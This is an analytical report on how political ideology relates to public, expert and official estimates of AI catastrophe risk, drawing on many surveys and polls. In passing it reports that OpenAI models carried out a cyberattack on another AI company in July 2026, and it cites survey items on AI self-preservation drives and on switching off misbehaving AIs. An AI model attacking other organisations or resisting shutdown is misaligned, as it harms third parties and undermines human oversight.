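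Those forecasts appear to predict much faster progress than the spring 2026 survey, in which only 28% expected AI to be better than professional scientists at research by 2036. People didn't necessarily become more sceptical. The 2018 question asked for the probability that AI would reach a lower bar, the median human, and a person with no idea may well answer 50%. A party gap in dates could also come from how people interpret or answer the question, for example if one party has a more demanding idea of what counts as powerful AI.

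The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey comes closest to providing the data needed here. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs it to track views on AIs that might have feelings. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report on the 2021 and 2023 rounds, which had 3,500 respondents in total, and give a median forecast of five years until sentient AI. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* adds medians of two years for artificial general intelligence, five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence usually means something close to human-level AI, so the three-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the labels.

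The supplementary survey of May to July 2023, described by the Sentience Institute (2023), asked about timelines, extinction risk and regulation, and recorded political orientation. Its data could therefore show directly whether liberals or conservatives expected powerful AI sooner, but the headline medians are for the public as a whole.

In AIMS, politics did predict another kind of forecast. The Sentience Institute analysed answers from 2,401 people in the 2021 and 2023 rounds, who imagined a future in which sentient AI is widespread and forecast, for example, whether people would exploit AI labour, treat AIs cruelly or campaign for their rights. Political orientation was a significant predictor of all six forecasts, with age, the tendency to see human qualities in machines and other traits held fixed. This fits the spring pattern, in which politics mattered for consequences, but the forecasts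 concern how people will treat sentient AIs once they exist, not the danger from AIs.

The choice of sample also matters. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* compared 1,099 adults from the polling company Ipsos with 1,510 from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. Prolific's representative samples use quotas for political affiliation, while the Ipsos sample matched the census on traits such as age and income, none of them political. A political gap in expected dates would deserve much confidence only if it appeared in both samples.

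A better survey would ask each person for two numbers, the chance that someone builds superhuman AI by a given year and the chance of catastrophe if they do. The Economist/YouGov poll came close to asking for the second. It asked whether people agreed with a statement adapted from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Among all adults, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Agreeing doesn't imply any particular timeline, since a person can agree and also think that nobody will ever build one.

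## Political views and estimates among experts and officials

Pollsters surveying the public nearly always record people's politics but seldom ask for a probability of AI catastrophe. Researchers have collected such probabilities from thousands of specialists, but they rarely publish a comparison between specialists of different political views, so most of this data has not been used to test whether ideology drives expert estimates.

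Experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe vary widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Both know the technology well, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain the difference. Their political views might, but so might their training, how they imagine powerful AI, or how much time they have spent on arguments about safety.

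### What surveys of experts record

The largest expert survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 the researchers wrote to about 18,500 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The researchers asked them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The average was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

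Grace and colleagues found that researchers in universities and in industry both gave a median extinction estimate of 5%. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave 10%, compared with 5% for North America and Europe. People who had thought a lot about the question gave 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would match people at every task by 2047. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected this sooner, while years in the field and number of citations made no significant difference.

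None of these traits is political. Region comes closest, since governments and newspapers discuss AI differently across countries, but countries also differ in many other ways. The median estimate in one region is double that in another, so background can be associated with large differences even among people who publish at the same conferences.

The effect of having thought about the subject is less certain than it looks. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of those who had thought a lot about it gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. But only 38% of all respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. For all three figures to be right, almost nobody who had given the subject a middling amount of thought could have answered 10% or more. That is hard to believe, so the medians are a safer guide.

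With one question about politics, this survey would have been a good test of whether politics predicts researchers' extinction estimates. The 1,321 answers to the extinction question have a standard deviation of 23 points. Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning researchers were equally numerous, and politics predicted their estimates as strongly as ideology predicted Americans' concern about extinction in September 2026, with a correlation of 0.17. The two groups' average estimates would then differ by about eight points, for example 12% and 20%. The margin of error on that gap would be about 2.5 points, so the survey would very likely have detected it.

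Politics could also affect who replies. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and did not respond, and found that researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and women 66% as likely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on a 2019 survey, reports that respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work in universities. Survey teams can look up these traits online, but not how someone votes, so these checks would not show whether people who dislike regulation were less likely to respond.

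In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of about 3% for human extinction by AI before 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave about 0.4%. Months of debate between the two groups did little to narrow the gap. The institute mainly compared kinds of expertise rather than political groups, so whether politics contributed to the gap remains open.

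Comparing estimates across political groups would require asking everyone the same question, because wording greatly affects the answers. Grace and colleagues cite work by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on the question's format. People who first saw the odds of some rare events gave far lower figures. If a survey of mostly left-leaning academics used one format and a survey of mostly libertarian engineers used another, their results would differ for reasons unrelated to politics.

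### Tool or agent

Field surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year, and looked for the beliefs behind their disagreement. The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements referred to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

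The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The table gives the average ratings by occupation for six of the nine statements.

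| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
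| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The clusters are tendencies rather than two separate camps. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, at least 20% agreed with both. The column for safety researchers calls for caution because it probably describes seven people, as every average in it is a multiple of one seventh.

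Respondents familiar with ideas from AI safety were more likely to hold the agent view. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew the idea well or fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

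These differences are modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which explains about 5% of the variance. About 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is roughly four people.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. The reverse is also possible, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Recruitment made this more likely, because most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme in AI safety that also funded the survey. In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each person to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article. None had a clear effect on opinion, which gives little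 support to the idea that information changes minds.

Results from the Harvard lecture conflict with both findings. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, attendees' prior exposure to the arguments didn't predict their estimates before the talk. The event raised the estimates of people with little prior exposure by an average of 12 points, while none of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down. An hour of argument from an invited speaker is a stronger intervention than a short passage in an online form, and people who choose to attend such a lecture may be unusually open to the argument. Attendees also chose the topic whether or not they knew much about it, which could hide a link between familiarity and worry that exists among researchers in general.

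Neither survey's published results cover politics. The Harvard audience answered five questions, on probability, confidence, priority, occupation and prior exposure. Field told participants that the survey collected no personal information, and reports results by occupation, familiarity and preferred timing. Nobody has checked Field's clusters to see whether people who favour free markets see AI as a tool and people who distrust companies see it as an agent, though that would be a natural guess.

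A left-right scale might miss the loyalties that matter most among experts. Field remarks that online debate about AI risk has started to turn tribal, with people calling one another "doomer" or "accelerationist". Two researchers who vote for the same party can be on opposite sides of that debate. If group loyalty shifts expert estimates, it could do so through these newer groups without showing up in a comparison of Democrats and Republicans.

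### AI researchers on whether AI could have experiences

The best available test of whether politics predicts AI researchers' views on AI is about subjective experience. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view, and what developers and governments should do about it. These forecasts aren't catastrophe estimates, because a system's ability to feel doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

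The study is still relevant because it drew on the same population of researchers as the 2023 survey. Dreksler and colleagues emailed a random sample from Grace and colleagues' list of authors, and 6.2% of those who received the email took part. They asked participants to place themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), then used regressions to predict each answer from left-right position, age, gender, religiosity and how often participants used tools such as ChatGPT.

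Politics did not significantly predict the forecasts of either the public or researchers. Each forecast was the year by which a person thought there was a 50% chance that a machine with subjective experience would exist. None of the five traits studied predicted the public's forecasts. Among researchers, only use of AI did, with frequent users giving earlier dates. Researchers who used AI tools more than once a day gave a median of 2043, while those who had tried them once or twice and stopped gave a median of 2088.

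The regression is weak evidence that politics makes no difference, because a few researchers gave dates thousands of years away. Judging by the spread of answers in the published tables, the researchers' dates have a standard deviation of over 500 years. If their politics typically varied by about two points on the scale, the margin of error on the political coefficient would be about 25 years per point. A difference of a century between two researchers five points apart might then not show up in the regression, although most researchers' dates fell between the 2030s and 2100. Dreksler and colleagues warn that outliers distort the coefficient for AI use, and the same outliers affect the one for politics. Converting the dates to ranks first would have made a better test.

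Views about policy and protection did vary with politics. Respondents rated these on five-point scales, which prevent extreme outliers and so make an effect easier to detect. The table lists the significant associations that Dreksler and colleagues describe.

| Subject | Researchers further to the right | Members of the public further to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of AIs with subjective experience | Slightly less support for legal protection and for personal care | Less support for legal protection, personal care and "computing rights" such as access to energy |
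| Whose welfare society should protect | Less support for such AIs, more for businesses | Less support for such AIs, more for businesses |
| Whose expertise should count in detecting experience | More weight on policymakers and the public | Less weight on neuroscientists and psychologists, moral philosophers and philosophers of mind |
| Government regulation | No association reported | Less support for regulating now, more for never regulating |

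Right-wing views were much more strongly associated with support for protecting businesses among researchers than among the public, so expertise evidently doesn't remove the link between politics and judgements about whose interests count.

Dreksler and colleagues called these regressions exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the results may be flukes. They ran roughly 38 regressions for each group, or about 76 tests of politics. If politics made no difference, about four would be significant by chance. The table lists 16 associations, so most of them are probably real, though nobody can tell which.

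The direction of the effects is clearer than their size, and political labels may also mean different things in the two samples. Quotas made the American public sample politically representative, while the researchers came from many countries, including China and Israel, where "right" suggests different policies. This might help explain why researchers on the right gave more weight to policymakers and the public, while Americans on the right gave less weight to nearly every group they rated.

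Researchers and the public also differed more on policy than on forecasts. Both groups gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. But 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers were almost evenly split, with 41% for and 40% against. The public was also more likely to think that AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without it (59%, compared with 46% of researchers), which may explain part of the policy gap. This was the study's closest question to one about catastrophe. Dreksler and colleagues report a link between the public's answers to it and their use of AI, but no link with politics.

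### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Politicians' estimates can affect what governments do, even though politicians are not experts on AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials in American counties, towns and cities, conducted in spring 2022 and spring 2023. The 1,028 respondents included 582 Republicans and 371 Democrats. The surveys did not cover state legislators, who write more of the country's AI law.

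The officials rated 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, from surveillance and jobs to war between great powers, and then rated policies. Hatz and colleagues used regressions that controlled for gender, age, education, race and several features of the officials' districts. Party significantly predicted ratings for only 2 of the 17 effects, but it did so for 13 of the 15 specific policies and for general support for regulating AI.

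Hatz and colleagues coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans is twice the published coefficient. Answers were on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Outcome | Coefficient | Republicans compared with Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve physical health | −0.18 | 0.36 lower |
| AI will improve quality of life | −0.16 | 0.32 lower |
| Government should regulate AI | −0.36 | 0.73 lower |
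| Rules to make deployed AI safe, robust and fair | −0.31 | 0.61 lower |
| Bias audits of AI used in hiring | −0.39 | 0.77 lower |
| Higher corporate taxes | −0.66 | 1.32 lower |
| Universal basic income | −0.86 | 1.72 lower |

Republican officials were more pessimistic than Democratic officials about how AI would affect health and quality of life, but they wanted less regulation. If officials had based their policy choices mainly on these forecasts, Republicans should have favored regulation more than Democrats did. The Republican officials' pessimism also fits polls from the time, in which Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in daily life.

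Some of the partisan policy gaps have little to do with AI, since Democrats and Republicans disagreed about basic income and corporate taxes long before ChatGPT. The gap on rules for safe, robust and fair AI is a better guide to views on risk. It was about a third as wide as the gap on basic income, but nearly twice as wide as either gap in expected effects.

Hatz and colleagues could easily have missed a gap of a quarter of a point between the parties on the other 15 forecasts, but almost certainly not one as wide as the gap on regulation. Each coefficient has a margin of error of about 0.1, or about 0.2 for the gap between the parties, and the researchers used a stricter significance threshold because they ran many tests.

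The coefficients describe the party gap in 2022, because a separate term measures any change by 2023. That term was never significant, but the raw figures suggest the parties came closer on regulation. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which cut the gap from 32 points to 16. Over the same year, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Different people answered each year, so some of these changes may come from who took part.

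The survey of these officials had no question about extinction. The closest one was about great power war, which 56% expected AI to make more likely, with no significant difference by party. Officials with more education were less worried about such a war, and education and gender predicted their expectations about AI's effects at least as often as party did. The survey ended more than three years before the wide gap between liberals and conservatives appeared among the public. It is good evidence that party shaped officials' policy views more than their forecasts in 2022 and 2023, but it can't show whether that was still true in 2026.

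### Economists and immigration researchers

In other fields, researchers have measured experts' values and estimates in the same survey. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American research universities. The economists gave numerical estimates, such as how far a higher minimum wage reduces teenage employment, with a range around each one. They also reported their party affiliation, their views on policy and their values, including how they weighed equality against efficiency.

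Economists' policy positions were more closely tied to their values than to their numerical estimates or party. Two economists could agree on how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate and still disagree about whether the losses were acceptable. Their estimates also varied widely, and the ranges they gave were too narrow given how much they disagreed.

If AI experts resemble these economists, an expert's support for a pause would be weak evidence of the probability they give to catastrophe, and it would be a mistake to infer from that support that their values had biased the estimate.

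*Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2024) links researchers' political views more directly to their estimates. It uses an experiment in which 158 social scientists, working in 71 teams, received the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had already stated their views on immigration policy. The teams ran 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

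Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find that it lowered support. The difference came from how the teams set up their analyses, such as which countries and years they included. These choices need not have been dishonest, since a researcher may simply check a surprising result harder than an expected one. Other participants gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

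An AI expert who estimates the chance of catastrophe has even more freedom than the immigration research teams, who shared a dataset. Nobody has data on past AI catastrophes, so the expert has to choose which historical comparisons to use, how to break the problem into steps and how much weight to give each argument. If values can shift results when everyone starts from the same data, they could plausibly shift an estimate that rests almost entirely on judgement.

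Immigration, however, was already one of the most divisive subjects in politics when the teams began their work. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues collected their estimates, the American parties barely differed on whether AI threatened human existence, so researchers had little basis for knowing which answer their side would prefer. A 2026 survey might well find a stronger link between experts' politics and their estimates, as has happened among the public, but that wouldn't show that politics had shaped the 2023 estimates.

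The experiment also didn't assign views on immigration at random. Some teams may have favoured immigration because earlier research had convinced them its effects were good, and that research may also have guided their choice of methods. Studies of AI experts would face the same problem, because experts' views on regulation may come partly from what they already believe about the danger.

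## Whether people take their view of AI risk from party leaders

Cue-taking could explain the American split over AI catastrophe, if the cause lies in recent American politics. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about what its members believe, and people who haven't thought much about a subject can take their opinion from it.

When an issue is new and not yet tied to a party, Democrats and Republicans answer polls about it in much the same way. Once a prominent politician takes a side, people who follow politics closely soon learn where their party stands, while others learn much later or never. Some supporters of the other party move the opposite way because they distrust the politician. If this happened with AI, the gap between the parties should have opened after leaders took sides, and it should be widest among people who follow politics closely.

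### The order of events

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026. His administration opposed new regulation throughout and promoted AI as a source of growth and a race with China. These cues were about policy, so a Republican could accept all of them and still think AI might kill everyone.

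On 14 September 2026, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax. Two days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with him. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic and listed AI risk with other supposed hoaxes, including climate change and the Russia investigation. His statements gave Republicans who heard them a position to adopt and identified Democrats as the opposing side.

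Other leaders sent weaker or more mixed signals. Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) described politicians of both parties as wanting rules when Trump made his remark, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley was already attacking the AI companies. Democrats had no message as simple as Trump's. Five days after his remark, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that neither party was willing to exploit public mistrust of AI companies before the November midterm elections.

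The table sets these events beside the polls. A positive gap means that Democrats or liberals were the more worried group.

| When | Event | Poll and gap |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on AI | |
| April 2025 | | UMass Amherst, threat to humanity's future: +7 |
| 18 Feb to 1 March 2026 | | YouGov, any technology ending the human race: +9 |
| June 2026 | Trump issues his own order | |
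| July 2026 | OpenAI models carry out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company | |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower development | |
| About mid-September 2026 | | YouGov, AI ending humanity, by ideology: +17 |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump calls the danger a hoax | |
| 15 to 16 September 2026 | | *Trump and AI*, safety as first priority: +7 |
| 18 to 21 September 2026 | | Economist/YouGov, AI risks very serious: +24 |
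| Early November 2026 | Trump accepts some guardrails | |

The 17-point gap is the most important of these, and it can be roughly dated from the running numbers YouGov gives its articles. The article reporting the gap comes about three fifths of the way between the article on a poll of 28 to 31 August and the one on a poll of 18 to 21 September, so staff probably began writing it around 14 September. The interviews came before that, which would put most or all of them before the hoax remark. They could have overlapped with the remark by a day or two, but Trump would still have had very little time to change anybody's mind.

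So the remark probably didn't cause the 17-point gap. Earlier cues might have, but the timing doesn't fit those well either. Trump had been promoting AI for more than a year when YouGov found the parties nine points apart in their concern that some technology would end the human race, and only four points apart in a separate spring survey that named AI. If his enthusiasm for AI had been enough to cause the 17-point gap, the earlier gaps should have been wider.

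Trump's later statements were softer. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's bad elements needed careful management, though he still opposed "any form of robust regulation". These statements came too late to affect the September polls, but the next survey could test their influence. If conservatives follow Trump, their concern should rise somewhat, and if liberals react against him, theirs should stop rising or fall.

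It is easier to find out whether the party gap is widest among attentive people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asks respondents how much they have heard about AI and what impact they expect it to have. Comparing the party gap among those who have heard a great deal with the gap among those who have heard little would directly check this part of the account.

### Why the flat conservative figure settles less than it seems to

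From 2023 to September 2026, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives. Republicans may still have followed Trump, even though their concern should then have dropped further if nothing else had changed. News about AI became much more alarming over the same period, and conservatives might have become more worried if Trump had not reassured them.

Call the effect of news *n*, and assume for now that it raised concern equally in both groups. Call the amount by which conservatives followed Trump *f*, and the amount by which liberals reacted against him *r*. The changes are then

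- conservatives: *n* − *f* = −1
- liberals: *n* + *r* = 19

Subtracting the first from the second gives *r* + *f* = 20, whatever *n* is. If the news had no effect, liberal reaction accounts for 19 of the 20 points. If the news would have raised everybody's concern by 19 points, liberals didn't react against Trump, and following accounts for all 20. We can't tell from the polls which of these extremes is closer to the truth without an independent estimate of *n*.

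A few findings hint at how much news affected worry about AI. In YouGov's surveys, the share of all Americans who were concerned was almost the same in spring 2026 as in April 2023, so news had little visible effect over that period. It probably had some effect more recently, since worry also rose in September in Britain, where Trump leads no party and few people would take a cue from him. American independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on how serious AI's risks were, as one would expect if alarming news had moved most people and something had held Republicans back. Independents are a poor control group, though, because most lean towards one of the parties and may take its cues.

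The assumption that news affected both groups equally is also doubtful. Early in 2026, 52% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans had heard a great deal or a lot about AI. If news explained the whole 19-point liberal rise and worked in proportion to exposure, conservatives would have risen by about 14 points (19 × 39/52). They fell by one, which leaves about 15 points of the gap unexplained. This calculation treats party and ideology as the same thing, but different exposure to news is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the gap.

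### What Republicans made of Trump's position

*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken in the two days after the hoax remark, shows that Republicans had adopted little of Trump's message. The margin of error is four points for the full sample and larger for each party.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's work as president | 4% | 77% | 32% |
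| Approve of his handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Disapprove of his handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Put safety first on AI | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Put innovation first on AI | 10% | 18% | 10% |

At least 37% of Republicans approved of Trump's work overall without approving of his handling of AI. Nearly three quarters of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, only seven points fewer than among Democrats. When asked in the same poll which of the two Trump himself put first, 42% of Republicans chose innovation, 28% chose safety and 30% weren't sure. Many of them therefore either hadn't noticed his position or had understood it differently. Some had reason to understand it differently, because Trump had said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and a supporter could take that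 as a promise of safety.

Among Democrats, 86% disapproved of Trump's AI policy, close to the 95% who disapproved of his work in general. Their opinion of Trump may have largely shaped their opinion of the policy. This fits Democrats reacting against Trump better than it fits Republicans following him, but Democrats could also have disliked the policy on its merits.

Republicans seem to have been no more persuaded two weeks later. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September, 91% of adults thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI and 7% did not. Republicans made up 27% of adults in Gallup's figures for 2025, so even if everyone in the 7% was a Republican, about three quarters of the party still didn't accept that guardrails were unimportant.

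Republican voters had disagreed with the administration on AI before. The administration wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and in three polls between June and November 2025, the Institute for Family Studies (2026) found overwhelming opposition to this in both parties. But probably few of those voters knew the White House's position.

Neither party has a reputation for being more trustworthy on AI, which also suggests the cues were weak. Fox News (2026) asked voters in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Among Republicans, 13% preferred the Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune in October, few people thought either party had an advantage, though 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on AI.

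AI also matters little to most voters, and Jain found that this holds even for most of those who think it likely to cause extinction. Cues from party leaders could most easily sway people with loosely held opinions, but those people also have the least reason to pay attention.

### Companies, news and changing labels

Liberals may have been reacting against the technology companies as much as against Trump. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios reports that the party gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Republicans were also more likely to say that their opinion of AI itself had become more positive in the past year (44%, against 35% of Democrats).

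Anthropic was the exception, with a party gap of only one point. It ranked fifteenth overall, while OpenAI ranked sixty-eighth. Early in the year, Anthropic had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its products carry much the same dangers as OpenAI's, and its leaders warn about them at least as loudly. If Democrats had turned against AI companies because they feared the technology, Anthropic's reputation should have suffered too.

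Some Democrats may have liked Anthropic because Trump didn't, which would be a reaction against a party leader's cue. Others may have approved of the refusal for its own sake, since Democrats worry more than Republicans about surveillance. The reputation scores can't separate these motives. They also don't measure fear of catastrophe, and a person can admire a company while thinking the AI it builds is very dangerous.

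Differences between generations could explain only a little of the party gap. Axios also suggests that the Democratic shift may have come from young voters, who lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. In the survey, 42% of Gen Z, the youngest generation, thought AI would hurt the job prospects and pay of people in their position. The share was 39% in Generation X, 37% among baby boomers and 33% among millennials.

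News of real incidents is a stronger alternative to the explanation that people take cues from party leaders. Liberals who read in July that OpenAI's models had attacked another company had a reason to worry that didn't come from any politician. But conservatives could read the same story, so news explains the gap between the two groups only if liberals saw more of it, believed it more readily, or already held beliefs that made it more alarming, such as a low opinion of the companies involved.

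Even under generous assumptions, changes in who calls themselves liberal leave about 15 of the 19 points unexplained. Few people would probably change their political label over an issue so few consider important. Researchers could rule this out with the Annenberg survey, because most of its respondents took part in both rounds. They could group respondents by the party they named in the first interview and follow those fixed groups. Doing the same with interviews from after September would show how much of the later gap came from people changing their minds.

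### What experiments could add

The most relevant academic study is "Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI", by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. Dolan (2026) describes it in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. The researchers asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs. They found four sets of beliefs using latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers.

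One group expected AI to help workers and lower prices. Another expected companies to use it to replace workers and cut costs at consumers' expense. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred policies to help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs correlated with party preferences, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit the division.

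This warning is about what politicians could do, and the survey didn't test whether they had done it. As Dolan describes it, the study measured existing beliefs and didn't randomly assign people to see party messages, so it can't show whether voters took their economic beliefs from their leaders or chose a party partly because of those beliefs. The study also didn't cover extinction. An appeal about lost jobs could make people more hostile to AI without changing their catastrophe estimates.

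Message tests by the consultancy Engagious (2026) provide some evidence about messengers. In the first round, held no later than August, Engagious told respondents that they should worry about catastrophic risks from AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. If the dates are right, many conservatives were unmoved by the warnings before Trump called them a hoax.

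The result is surprising partly because Musk worked for Trump in 2025, which might have given his name some weight with conservatives. It is also surprising that liberals accepted a warning from the heads of companies that their side increasingly dislikes. They may have thought that an executive who calls his own product dangerous has little reason to lie. Conservatives may have rejected the messengers, or they may have rejected the claim regardless of who made it. Only a comparison with the same warning from other people would show which. Engagious also found that respondents supported six policy proposals on AI whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the messages may have had little effect on support for policy.

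A proper test would give randomly assigned groups the same statement that AI could end humanity. One group would see no speaker named, another would learn that Trump rejects the statement, and a third would learn that Democratic leaders agree with it. Differences between the groups' catastrophe estimates would measure the effect of the leaders' positions. Toscano and Stone ran a partial version of this test, in which they randomly assigned parties to candidates but measured votes instead of catastrophe estimates.

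The test would need a large sample. Suppose that 44% of Republicans are concerned without a cue and that Trump's name lowers this by seven points. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group would need about 800 Republicans, more than twice as many as an ordinary national poll reaches in total. Many Republicans have also already heard that the danger is a hoax, including some who would be in the group shown no cue, so the measured effect would be smaller than the real one.

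### How state legislators came to disagree

Politicians also have to work out where their party stands on a new issue. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how this happened with AI in state legislatures, using a survey of 129 legislators from late 2021 to early 2022 and four case studies of laws passed between 2019 and 2022. It identifies four possible triggers of conflict between the parties.

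| Trigger | Where the parties mostly agreed | Where they divided |
|---|---|---|
| How legislators define the problem | Secrecy of the software that assesses defendants before trial (Idaho, 2019) | Racial discrimination in insurance pricing (Colorado, 2021) |
| Which policy tool they propose | Telling job applicants that AI will review their video interviews (Illinois, 2019) | Making employers report applicants' race (Illinois, 2021) |
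| Who takes part in the debate | Academics, on facial recognition (Colorado, 2022) | Insurers against civil rights and consumer groups (Colorado, 2021) |
| Which area of policy AI is placed in | Planning for natural disasters | Consumer protection |

The Idaho case shows how redefining the problem can defuse a conflict. Supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. Its Republican sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature dropped the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias and passed the rest unanimously. In Colorado, where the argument over insurance stayed on discrimination, every Republican opposed the bill. A year later, some of them supported limits on facial recognition.

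In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. They disagreed much more about remedies, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favouring formal government regulation. The parties also differed by about 31 points on increasing the government's own expertise in AI.

The agreement on risk is less certain than the disagreement on remedies. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, including about 43 Democrats. The margin of error on the six-point gap is roughly 16 points, so the survey could have missed a sizeable difference in concern. It also predates ChatGPT and didn't ask about extinction.

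Still, the study helps explain why fear of extinction took so long to divide the public. Jacobson and her colleagues found that conflict began when legislators connected AI to something the parties already fought about, such as race or the regulation of business. Human extinction had no such connection in 2023. Trump made several in one day when he linked it to climate change, the Russia investigation and his rivals' motives. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks had already described AI alarm as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

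### Climate change

Climate change is the obvious precedent, and Trump himself drew the comparison. In the late 1990s Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to think that global warming had begun. Over the next decade that belief became much more common among Democrats and slightly less common among Republicans. Meanwhile Al Gore, a Democratic former vice-president, became the best-known climate campaigner, and George W. Bush, a Republican president, rejected the Kyoto treaty on emissions. YouGov's figures on AI show a similar pattern, with a steep rise in one party and almost no change in the other, but the AI gap opened in about three years.

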